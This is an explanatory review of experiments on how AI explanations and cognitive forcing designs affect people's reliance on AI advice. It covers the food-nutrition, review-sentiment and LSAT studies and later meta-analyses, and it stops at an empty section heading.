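# AI explanations and cognitive forcing: when accuracy and reasoning measures disagree

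## How experiments on AI advice are set up, and what they measure

In an AI-advised decision, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. A loan officer might see a predicted risk of default next to an application, or a doctor a suggested diagnosis next to a patient's results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that in experiments to that date, people with an AI typically did better than people without one, but usually worse than the AI alone. Most experiments have not found the complementary performance that many researchers expected, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. A leading explanation is that people accept the AI's advice when it is wrong, even on questions they would have got right unaided.

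Researchers have tried to fix this by accompanying the AI's recommendation with an explanation of why the AI made it, such as highlighted words, similar examples or a written argument. They have also tried cognitive forcing, an approach from medicine that changes the task so that people have to stop and think before they can accept a recommendation. Which approach looks better depends a good deal on what the experimenter measures.

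### A typical experiment

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a good example of this type of experiment. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each saw 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. One group, the no-AI baseline, answered without help. Another group saw only an AI's recommended answer. The main group saw a recommendation with explanation, the standard design in this field, in which both appear at once with the task. The explanation was four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar for half of the questions, and a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised for the other half.

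The AI was simulated. The researchers wrote its recommendations beforehand, made 75% of them correct, and placed the six errors at fixed positions in the sequence. Buçinca and her co-authors simulated the AI again in their 2021 experiment because, they said, they wanted to control the type and frequency of its errors. A trained model's errors may fall on the same questions that people find hard, which makes it difficult to tell whether a person's mistake came from bad advice or from the difficulty of the question.

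Experimenters who simulate the AI choose its error rate, which heavily affects the overall results. Each session also includes little wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, each participant used two of the designs and saw three wrong recommendations in each, so one person could accept bad advice at most three times per design. Statistical power therefore has to come from the number of participants.

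The no-AI baseline shows whether the AI helps at all. It also shows how well people do unaided on the questions where the AI will be wrong. Without that figure, a wrong answer after wrong advice is hard to interpret, because the person might have missed the question anyway.

Food is a popular subject because almost anyone can attempt a question about it, whereas judges and clinicians, as Buçinca and colleagues note in the 2021 paper, are expensive and hard to recruit. Participants in that study earned $2.50 for about fifteen minutes, with a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. People in that position may not treat advice as a doctor on a ward would. This is a fair doubt about the whole literature, and only experiments with professionals can settle it.

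### What explanations were supposed to do

Explanations were added in the hope that people would read them and catch the AI's mistakes. In one planted error from the 2020 experiment, for example, the simulated AI misidentified a photograph of churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so its recommendation was wrong. The explanation showed pictures of plates the AI had classed as similar, and anyone who compared them with the churros could see what had gone wrong and overrule the advice.

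This assumes that people make the comparison for every plate. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) thought this was probably false, since checking an explanation takes effort and people avoid effort. They suggested that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. An explanation could then even do harm, if its mere presence makes the AI look competent.

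### The measures

Immediate accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct while the AI is available. It may be the only measure an organisation needs if it cares only about getting correct answers now and will always have the AI.

Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, though researchers have competing formal definitions of it.

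Overreliance is the share of questions with wrong AI advice on which participants follow that advice. It doesn't directly measure how they think. When a question has only two possible answers, overreliance equals the error rate on those questions, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer must choose the right one. With more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. Participants in the 2021 experiment had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. When the standard designs gave wrong advice, participants followed it 64% of the time, chose another wrong ingredient 27% of the time, and chose the right one 8% of the time.

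A lower overreliance score does not prove that participants thought harder. On yes-or-no questions, a participant who rejected a quarter of all recommendations at random, without reading any explanations, would have an overreliance of 75%, compared with 100% for someone who accepted everything. Their underreliance would be 25%. A participant who agrees with wrong advice may also have reasoned carefully and made the same mistake independently. Overreliance is therefore indirect evidence about reasoning, and it means little without the underreliance figure and the no-AI baseline.

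Reasoning outcomes measure how people reached a decision or what they retained from it. They include engagement, scrutiny of the advice and learning. An experimenter can record how long someone spends on an explanation, or ask participants to think aloud as they work. Buçinca and colleagues used thinking aloud in a small in-person study in 2020, but warned that it may itself make people try harder than they otherwise would. Studies of learning usually measure incidental learning, the knowledge a person gains as a by-product of doing the task. This requires a later test without the AI. Someone who copies a very accurate AI can score very well on immediate accuracy without learning anything.

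Participants also rate each design after using it, typically by marking their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "I would like to use this system frequently." Other items ask about trust in the AI, the difficulty of the task and the complexity of the system. Ratings matter because people tend to abandon tools they dislike. But ratings are a poor guide to performance, and high trust is not necessarily good when a quarter of the advice is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) point to a parallel in education research, where students preferred passive instruction and believed they learned more from it, although objective tests showed they had learned more from active instruction, which was more demanding.

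### Why two designs can tie

A short piece of arithmetic connects several of these measures. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of questions on which its advice is right. Then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

This identity holds in any experiment, whatever the participants do, because every question falls into one group or the other. Its consequences are easier to see in an invented example, where an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right.

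| | Correct answers on the 75 questions with right advice | Correct answers on the 25 questions with wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Design B | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Accepting everything | 75 | 0 | 75 |

People using designs A and B have the same overall accuracy, 75%, but they accept wrong advice 76% of the time with design A and 40% of the time with design B. Higher underreliance offsets design B's advantage, since people reject correct advice 20% of the time with design B and 8% of the time with design A. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the question would also be right 75% of the time.

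The two designs tie because, with *p* at 0.75, questions with right advice count three times as much as the others. A 12-point drop in accuracy on them therefore cancels a 36-point gain on questions where the AI is wrong. At any other value of *p*, these two designs would not tie. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy could therefore find "no difference" between designs that lead people to treat bad advice very differently.

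### Quick and deliberate thinking

The usual account of why people accept bad advice comes from dual-process theory, a family of ideas in psychology that Daniel Kahneman made famous. According to the theory, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic and uses heuristics, or mental shortcuts. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. People rely on System 1 for most daily decisions, generally with good results, and much of what experts do well is fast pattern recognition of this sort. But the shortcuts also fail in systematic ways, for experts as well as novices.

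*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. If that holds for AI advice, a better explanation may not help much unless something prompts people to think deliberately, since they can glance at the explanation, feel reassured and move on.

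### Cognitive forcing in medicine

Doctors had worked on a similar problem for years. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry, a specialist in diagnostic error at Dalhousie University in Canada, claimed that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that physicians can learn to prevent them. He proposed that clinicians learn the common thinking errors and train themselves to take a deliberate corrective step whenever they recognise one.

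*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) later described a wider range of "forcing functions". The strictest make an error physically impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. The gentlest are rules that prompt a clinician to consider alternatives, for example by working through a checklist, ruling out the worst case before settling on a diagnosis, or looking for evidence for the opposite of the first impression. The paper also lists planned time-outs in the operating room among workplace strategies for slowing down.

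Designers of AI tools adopted the part of cognitive forcing that happens at the moment of decision. They use "cognitive forcing function" to mean a step in the task that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts deliberate thought. The best-known example is the answer-first design, in which a person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design in 2021, along with one that delayed the advice and one that let people request it with a button.

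The medical evidence for forcing functions is not very good. Croskerry and colleagues could list no published examples for several of them, including ruling out the worst case. Checklists had the most impressive results, with fewer bloodstream infections from catheters and fewer deaths after surgery, but those results come from carrying out procedures safely, which is different from reasoning to a diagnosis.

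Training in cognitive forcing has a weak record. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two common biases and compared them some three weeks later with 46 students who had not attended. On cases where an obvious but wrong diagnosis competed with a rarer correct one, 45% of each group got the answer right. The researchers did not randomise the students, and one seminar is a modest dose. There are positive results too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* speaks of "mixed success" and cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals with debiasing training made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, was less forgiving. He concluded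 that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, and that helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. (Norman was also one of the researchers on the seminar trial, so these are not wholly independent voices.)

Evidence about steps at the moment of decision is more relevant to AI interfaces, and the closest medical match is a randomised trial, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019). Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of them had to complete an on-screen checklist that prompted them to ask whether they were sure and to consider the opposite and the worst case. The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct answers and the control group 3.1, a difference well within chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest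 benefit, because most recruits dropped out, leaving fewer than half of the roughly 168 participants the researchers had wanted. There was also no statistically detectable increase in the time the checklist group took, which is perhaps more telling, and the researchers wondered whether people had simply clicked through the checklist. In separate interviews, doctors and students liked the tool and felt that it made them more thoughtful.

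Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) pooled 26 studies of workplace reasoning tools in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* and estimated that such tools can slightly improve diagnostic accuracy. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, most research on how doctors think has used experiments or simulations, so even these small improvements may not carry over to a busy ward. Buçinca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cognitive forcing at the moment of decision works better than education. That may be true, but education is a weak comparison, and the case for cognitive forcing in AI tools has to rest on experiments with AI advice.

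### Need for Cognition

Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. People with high scores tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply than people with low scores, who rely more on surface cues such as whether the source is an authority or a celebrity.

The trait matters for AI advice because forcing functions demand effort that some people enjoy and others avoid. An average improvement could therefore come almost entirely from participants who were already inclined to think hard. Public-health researchers use the term intervention-generated inequality when an intervention helps people overall but widens the gap between them. To check for this, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave participants a four-item version of the questionnaire and analysed high and low scorers separately.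 On average, the forcing designs helped the high scorers more.

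## Explanations that made people accept right and wrong advice: reviews and law-exam questions

By 2020 several experiments had reported that people make more accurate decisions when the AI explains its recommendation, on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting fake hotel reviews. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, thought these results showed much less than they seemed to. They ran an online experiment with 1,626 participants to test the effect of explanations when the AI is no more accurate than the person using it. Explanations hardly changed overall accuracy, but they seemed to make participants more likely to accept the AI's advice, including advice that was wrong.

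### The trouble with a superior AI

Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and compared the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Three of their examples follow. The nutrition figures come from the 2020 food experiment by Buçinca and her co-authors.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
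| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case the AI helped people, but it would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations that did not compare explanations with anything simpler, such as a confidence score.

With a gap in skill this wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them think. Suppose someone follows the AI on a randomly chosen share *a* of the questions and answers the rest alone. Their expected accuracy is

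own accuracy + *a* × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy).

For the fake hotel reviews, the gap is 35.9 points, so every extra ten points of blind agreement adds about 3.6 points of accuracy. Someone who followed the advice on a random 65% of the reviews would have scored about 74.6%, the same as people and AI scored together. An explanation that only made the AI look clever could therefore be mistaken for one that helped people judge its advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues later raised the same worry about such studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

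Not all of the early evidence was favourable. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations had no particular further benefit.

### An AI matched to its users

Bansal and colleagues wanted an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. They chose three tasks that need little training: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, judging Amazon book reviews the same way, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In pilots, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers left out ambiguous reviews and picked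 50 of each kind so that the AI's accuracy was 84%. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65%.

The AI was real, unlike the simulated one in the food experiments. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model that predates today's chatbots, separately for each task. The errors were the model's own, with eight in each set of reviews and seven among the LSAT questions.

Under these conditions, blind agreement barely improves accuracy. Unaided participants in the main experiment scored 82% on the beer reviews, two points below the AI, so a ten-point increase in blind agreement would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points. A sizeable improvement would have to come from knowing which recommendations to reject.

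### What the participants saw

Each participant worked in one condition, and each condition had around 100 people. One group had no AI, and the others had help from "Marvin", an AI character that hovered over the recommended answer.

In the simplest AI condition, participants saw the recommendation and a confidence score. The researchers had adjusted the confidence scores for the reviews to match more closely how often the model was right. They used this condition as their baseline, instead of the recommendation alone, because most AI models can produce a confidence score and seeing one can help people make better decisions. An explanation would be worth adding only if it improved on this baseline.

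A second group also saw an explanation of the top answer. For a review, the explanation highlighted the words that most favoured the recommendation. If Marvin wrongly called a review positive, the explanation highlighted the praise, and a hurried reader could stop there and miss the complaints at the end. Explanations of the top two answers also highlighted, in another colour, the words that favoured the opposite verdict.

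The researchers devised adaptive explanations based on a pilot on beer reviews with 50 people per condition. In the pilot, explaining only the top answer slightly improved accuracy when the advice was right and reduced it when the advice was wrong. Explaining both answers weakened this effect but was less helpful when the AI was right. In the adaptive design, participants saw only the case for the recommendation when the AI's confidence was above about 89%, and they also saw the case for the other answer when it was lower. The AI, Marvin, was right on 24 of the 25 high-confidence reviews in each set and 18 of the 25 low-confidence ones, so participants saw a counter-argument for seven of its eight errors.

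The highlights came from LIME, a popular program that estimates which words most influenced a model's answer. Participants in the pilot had complained that some explanations made little sense, so the main experiment added a version of the adaptive design in which one of the researchers chose the phrases by hand. This version was meant to show how much effect a very good explanation could have.

The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so people wrote all of them. One of the researchers took the explanations of the correct answers from the preparation book and shortened each to at most two sentences. The book contained no arguments for the wrong options, so the researchers wrote one for each, in the same tone and at about the same length.

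This makes the LSAT task an unusual test of AI explanations. When Marvin was wrong, participants read a competent human-written argument for a false conclusion, and the argument did not show how the model had reached its answer. There was no obvious clue like the churros in the food experiment, so participants had to find the flaw in the argument themselves, which was roughly the original task.

### Feedback and pay

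Participants found out after every review whether they had answered correctly, and the LSAT procedure was very similar. This feedback gave them a chance to learn how much to trust Marvin, which many experiments of this kind do not offer.

The pay was meant to discourage blind agreement. For the reviews, participants earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if more than 95%. Someone who copied Marvin throughout would get 84% and miss both bonuses. But they would still earn $2.10 for their 42 correct answers, slightly more than the roughly $2.05 an unaided person with average accuracy would earn. Copying was therefore a poor strategy only for people who thought they could get more than 90% right.

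The LSAT payment scheme was weaker still, with 30 cents per correct answer and bonus thresholds at 30%, 50% and 85%. Copying Marvin gave 65%, enough to clear the two lower thresholds. Some participants may therefore have accepted bad advice because accepting everything paid reasonably well for very little work.

### Better than either alone, with or without explanations

In every condition with an AI, participants achieved the complementary performance that the earlier studies had failed to find. On the beer reviews, participants who saw only confidence scores averaged 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Agreeing with the AI at random would have produced an average between 82% and 84%, so participants must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The relative gain over unaided people was 20.1% on the LSAT questions and only 2.2% on the book reviews.

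Complementary performance has also occurred with a weaker AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants answered first, saw advice from an AI that was right 58% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's advice, with and without explanations.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants did no better with explanations than with confidence scores alone. On the beer reviews, those who saw the top answer explained averaged 88%, against 89% with confidence scores alone. The difference was not significant for beer reviews (*p* = 0.24), book reviews (*p* = 0.22) or LSAT questions (*p* = 0.64). Explaining two answers was no better or worse than explaining one. Adaptive explanations did not beat confidence scores on any task, and hand-picked phrases were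 not significantly better than those chosen by LIME.

### Right advice and wrong advice

The researchers then divided the questions by whether Marvin was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the top answer raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. They write in the abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

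The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The paper reports significance tests for overall accuracy but not for the split between right and wrong advice. Everyone who worked on the beer reviews also saw the same eight errors, so the result depends partly on those particular reviews, and adding participants would not change that.

The exception was book reviews, where explaining the top answer improved accuracy by 5% when Marvin was wrong. The researchers suggest that Marvin erred mostly on reviews that most people judged correctly by themselves. Participants who learned straight away that Marvin had misjudged an easy review may have stopped deferring to it. Consistent with this, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One of them reported giving up on Marvin's advice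 after two incorrect answers.

The researchers are not entirely consistent about this. They later write that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors much more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the mistakes being easy to spot. The effect is also tiny, since five percent of eight reviews is less than half a review per participant, and chance could easily account for it.

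As intended, participants agreed with Marvin's low-confidence answers less often when they saw adaptive explanations than when they saw only the case for its answer. But Marvin was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so a participant who simply became more doubtful about all of them would reject more good advice than bad. Every one of the 25 had a highlighted counter-argument, so participants could not use its presence to identify the seven wrong answers.

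A later re-analysis of the LSAT data, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), supports this reading. It compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who had the same information, and divided their shortfall into the part due to accepting too much advice overall and the part due to accepting it on the wrong questions. Participants did accept more advice than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either part. This is roughly what one would expect when the person and the AI are about equally good, because how often the person accepts advice then matters much less than which questions they accept it on.

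### What the participants thought of it

Participants liked explanations somewhat more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only confidence scores rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases. The figures were 49% and 65% for book reviews, and 45% and 63% for the LSAT, where explaining the top two answers scored slightly higher, at 66%. Ratings for the other explanation designs were mostly close to those for confidence scores.

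Ratings were lower when people were asked about the explanations in particular, but more people found the hand-picked adaptive explanations useful than LIME's. The figures were 53% against 38% on beer reviews and 50% against 40% on book reviews. Accuracy was no higher with the explanations people preferred. The researchers had not planned any hypotheses about ratings, so they ran no significance tests on them.

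Participants also described in their own words how they had used Marvin. Of those who mentioned using the explanations for reviews, about three in ten said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and on the LSAT questions the figure was 2%. Explanations were mainly supposed to help people do this checking. The researchers point out that checking takes more effort on hard questions, and two of them, Fok and Weld, later made the difficulty of checking central to their account of why explanations fail.

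### Why an explanation might persuade

Bansal and colleagues link their result to an older finding in psychology. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine some possibility, and found that doing so left them more confident that it was true. He argued that to explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, and that they partly keep seeing the evidence that way afterward. The psychologist Edward Hirt has called this the "explanation bias".

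Koehler's subjects, however, produced their own explanations, whereas Marvin's users read somebody else's. Tešić and Hahn, citing Koehler among others, make the broader claim that providing an explanation for something consistently increases people's confidence in it. Someone reading a written argument for option C on the LSAT may well do what Koehler describes, trying out C as the answer and seeing how the argument fits. It is less obvious that a few coloured words in a beer review would have this effect, and the simpler explanation that highlights draw the eye to one side of the evidence seems just as good there.

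### Later experiments on acceptance

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes the significance tests that the 2021 paper lacks. In its experiment, adding a written explanation raised the share of right advice that participants accepted from 69.9% to 74.6% (*p* = 0.007). Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one (*p* = 0.515). Both changes go in the direction that Bansal and colleagues reported, but only the first is statistically significant. The data on wrong advice are compatible with anything from a small decrease in overreliance to a fair-sized increase. The researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

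Explanations do not always raise acceptance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype for drawing up nurses' rotas. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them, but neither their acceptance rate nor their confidence in their decisions changed significantly. The researchers concluded that participants had treated the explanations as reassurance rather than evaluating them as evidence. Other experiments, however, have found that written explanations from language models made people more likely to agree with the advice, as in the LSAT task.

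### Meta-analyses

Meta-analyses have mostly pooled accuracy, not how often people accepted the advice. They can therefore show whether explanations improve decisions, but not whether a null result hides a gain from accepting more right advice and an equal loss from accepting more wrong advice, as may have happened with the beer reviews.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by a very small amount, 0.09 standard deviations. On the beer reviews, where accuracy with confidence scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, that would be about half a point. Even this may be an overestimate, because studies at high risk of bias reported a benefit of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 in those at low risk.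 Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Highlights, similar examples and explanations of what would have changed the answer did not differ significantly in their effects.

The gap in skill between person and AI seems to matter far more than the explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, while their relative ability made a large difference. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments in which highlights marked the important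 parts of an image, likewise found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results and the features of the explanation had little effect.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from a newer analysis by the same team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI, and reported that people gained more from the AI when it provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002). They measured this gain relative to people working alone, the comparison that Bansal and colleagues had criticised. They also found bigger gains where the AI was better than the person, so if the systems with explanations tended to be stronger, that alone could produce the pattern. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they say that their analysis cannot isolate the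 effect of any one feature.

Explanations may help only when people can find out whether the AI was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) revisited the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and separated the experiments that told participants the correct answer after each question from those that did not. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they tended to do better, by 0.30, but the uncertainty around that figure is wide enough to include no benefit. Only ten of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment.

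The idea is plausible and might explain why people and AI did so well together on the reviews. But it does not show that the explanations helped there, because participants who saw only confidence scores got the same feedback and were just as accurate.

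## Two styles of explanation and the measures that disagreed about them

On the beer and book reviews, participants rated some explanations more highly than others but were no more accurate with them. Buçinca and colleagues had found a sharper mismatch in their 2020 food experiment. Most participants preferred one style of explanation but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the other. The preference also reversed when participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Both results matter because it is much easier to ask people what they like, or whether they can predict an AI's output, than to measure how well they decide.

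### Example plates and ingredient lists

The two styles were the photographs of similar plates and the lists of recognised ingredients. The researchers called the photographs inductive because participants had to reason from particular cases to a general pattern, working out for themselves what the plates had in common and what that implied about the fat content. They called the lists deductive because participants applied general knowledge about which ingredients are fatty to a particular plate.

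When the AI was wrong, its example plates were photographs of a different dish, as with the churros, and its ingredient lists named foods that were not there. In one case, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

The labels "inductive" and "deductive" may be too grand for the materials. One style used pictures and the other used words, so a difference in results may have nothing to do with induction or deduction.

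### Predicting the AI's answer

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict what the AI will decide, on the theory that anyone who can do this has understood the AI. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would really be making. They suspected it was a poor substitute because predicting the AI's answer forces people to attend to the explanation, which they can ignore when making a decision.

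The first experiment was a proxy task, with 183 participants after exclusions. For each of the 24 plates, participants learned the true fat content, saw the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. The explanations were example plates for one half of the session and ingredient lists for the other, in random order.

When asked which AI they would rather use to judge the fat content of food, 62% of participants chose the one that showed example plates, and 58% said they trusted it more. Ingredient lists took more thought, according to 61%. But participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with both styles, getting 64% right.

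That is not a good score, because participants knew the true answer and could have scored 75% by ignoring every explanation and assuming that the AI was always right. When the explanation contained an error, participants predicted correctly only about 40% of the time with either style, worse than tossing a coin. Presumably they often expected the AI to get the answer right despite the evidence of its mistake in the explanation. Even if a proxy task makes people look at explanations, it evidently doesn't ensure that they use them well.

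### Making the decision

In the second experiment, participants no longer saw the true fat content and had to give their own answers. Of the 102 people analysed, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, again in both styles. Another 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
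| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people now preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI used them, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, people did considerably better with the example plates (*p* = 0.01). Because the questions were yes-or-no, their accuracy implies overreliance of 37% with examples and 52% with lists.

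Overall accuracy was nearly the same for the two styles. Weighting the figures in the table by the AI's 75% accuracy gives about 74% for examples and 73% for lists. As with the invented designs A and B, a small advantage for lists after right advice (three points, well within chance) offset much of their large disadvantage after wrong advice.

### Did explanations do harm?

Explanations as a whole appeared to help. Participants who saw them made 74% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations (*p* = 0.02). Explanations could still make people accept wrong advice, even if they improve accuracy overall.

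The experiment shows that ingredient lists led to more overreliance than example plates, but not that they led to more than a bare recommendation would have. The paper does not split the accuracy of the recommendation-only group by whether the AI was right, and the group's overall accuracy of about 68% fits very different splits. If people in that group were right 71% of the time after right advice and 60% after wrong advice, then the ingredient lists raised accuracy by ten points where the AI was right and lowered it by twelve where it was wrong, for an overall gain of more than four points. If they were instead right 75% of the time after right advice and 48% after wrong advice, the lists did no harm.

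If anything, the comparison with unaided people favours explanations. Participants with no AI scored 46%, so they were more or less guessing. Someone who guessed that well and blindly followed the AI on a random 60% of the questions would be right 78% of the time after right advice, the same as participants with example plates, but only 18% of the time after wrong advice. Participants were right 63% and 48% of the time after wrong advice, so they must have been noticing many of the errors. The missing split would also help to show whether the explanations helped them do so or the recommendations simply looked odd.

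Another problem with the improvement from 68% to 74% is that the researchers' test treats about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw recommendations alone. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the *p*-value is probably too small. The comparison between the two styles does not have this problem, because it measures each person's accuracy with one style against their accuracy with the other.

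### Thinking aloud

To find out why people preferred a style that served them worse, the researchers asked eleven people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person and say what they were thinking. One participant who preferred ingredient lists reasoned that if the AI recognised a steak, "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do". This person treated a correctly named ingredient as a sign of expertise, although recognising steak is a different skill from estimating its fat content.

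However, eight of the eleven preferred the example plates and ten found them easier to understand, so most of the group resembled the people who had predicted the AI's answers, not those in the online decision task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about the explanations made participants think about them, much as having to predict the AI's answer did. If so, thinking aloud is a form of cognitive forcing, and using this standard method to study how people use a tool changes how they use it.

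The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Students in a laboratory differ from online workers in many ways besides talking. If people had no preference, at least eight out of eleven would still choose the examples by chance about one time in nine. The way participants handled errors doesn't fit the suggestion very well either. Many said that mistakes were easier to spot with example plates, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often with examples than with lists, the opposite of the online result. Some had not noticed that the dish differed from the four examples, and others thought it was close enough.

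*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives further reason to doubt that thinking aloud does much to prevent overreliance. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again while thinking aloud, with advice from an AI that was right on ten. For half of the questions, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong on a question they had got right alone, participants kept their correct answer only 43% of the time on the income task and 41% on the biographies. Talking through the explanation evidently did not prevent overreliance, but the study had no silent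 group for comparison, so it may still have helped a little.

### How much rests on the food experiments

The AI made only three mistakes in each half of the session, so the fifteen-point difference in error detection amounts to less than half a question per person. There is even weaker evidence that people preferred ingredient lists. About 41 of 65 people chose them, and if just one of those people had chosen differently, the *p*-value would have risen above 0.05.

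Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and that the main results matched in statistical significance. That is reassuring, because chance is much less likely to produce the same results twice. But they describe the replication in a single sentence, without the number of participants or the effect sizes, and it would have shared any peculiarities of the food task.

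The cause of the reversed preference is also uncertain. The two experiments had different participants and pay, and participants knew the true fat content only in the first. The wording of the explanations also changed slightly. In the second experiment, the ingredient list came with a statement that these ingredients did or did not exceed the fat threshold, which made it read more like an argument for the recommendation.

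The researchers suggest that effort explains the disagreement. In their account, people who had to study the explanations liked the easier style, while people making decisions could avoid the demanding ingredient lists by accepting the AI's answer, and may have taken the lists' difficulty as a sign of competence. The first experiment supports the claim that the lists took more thought, but the paper reports no ratings of mental effort from the second. A simpler possibility is that a list of ingredients is quick to skim and sounds authoritative, as it did to the participant with the steak.

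### Whether examples generally help people catch errors

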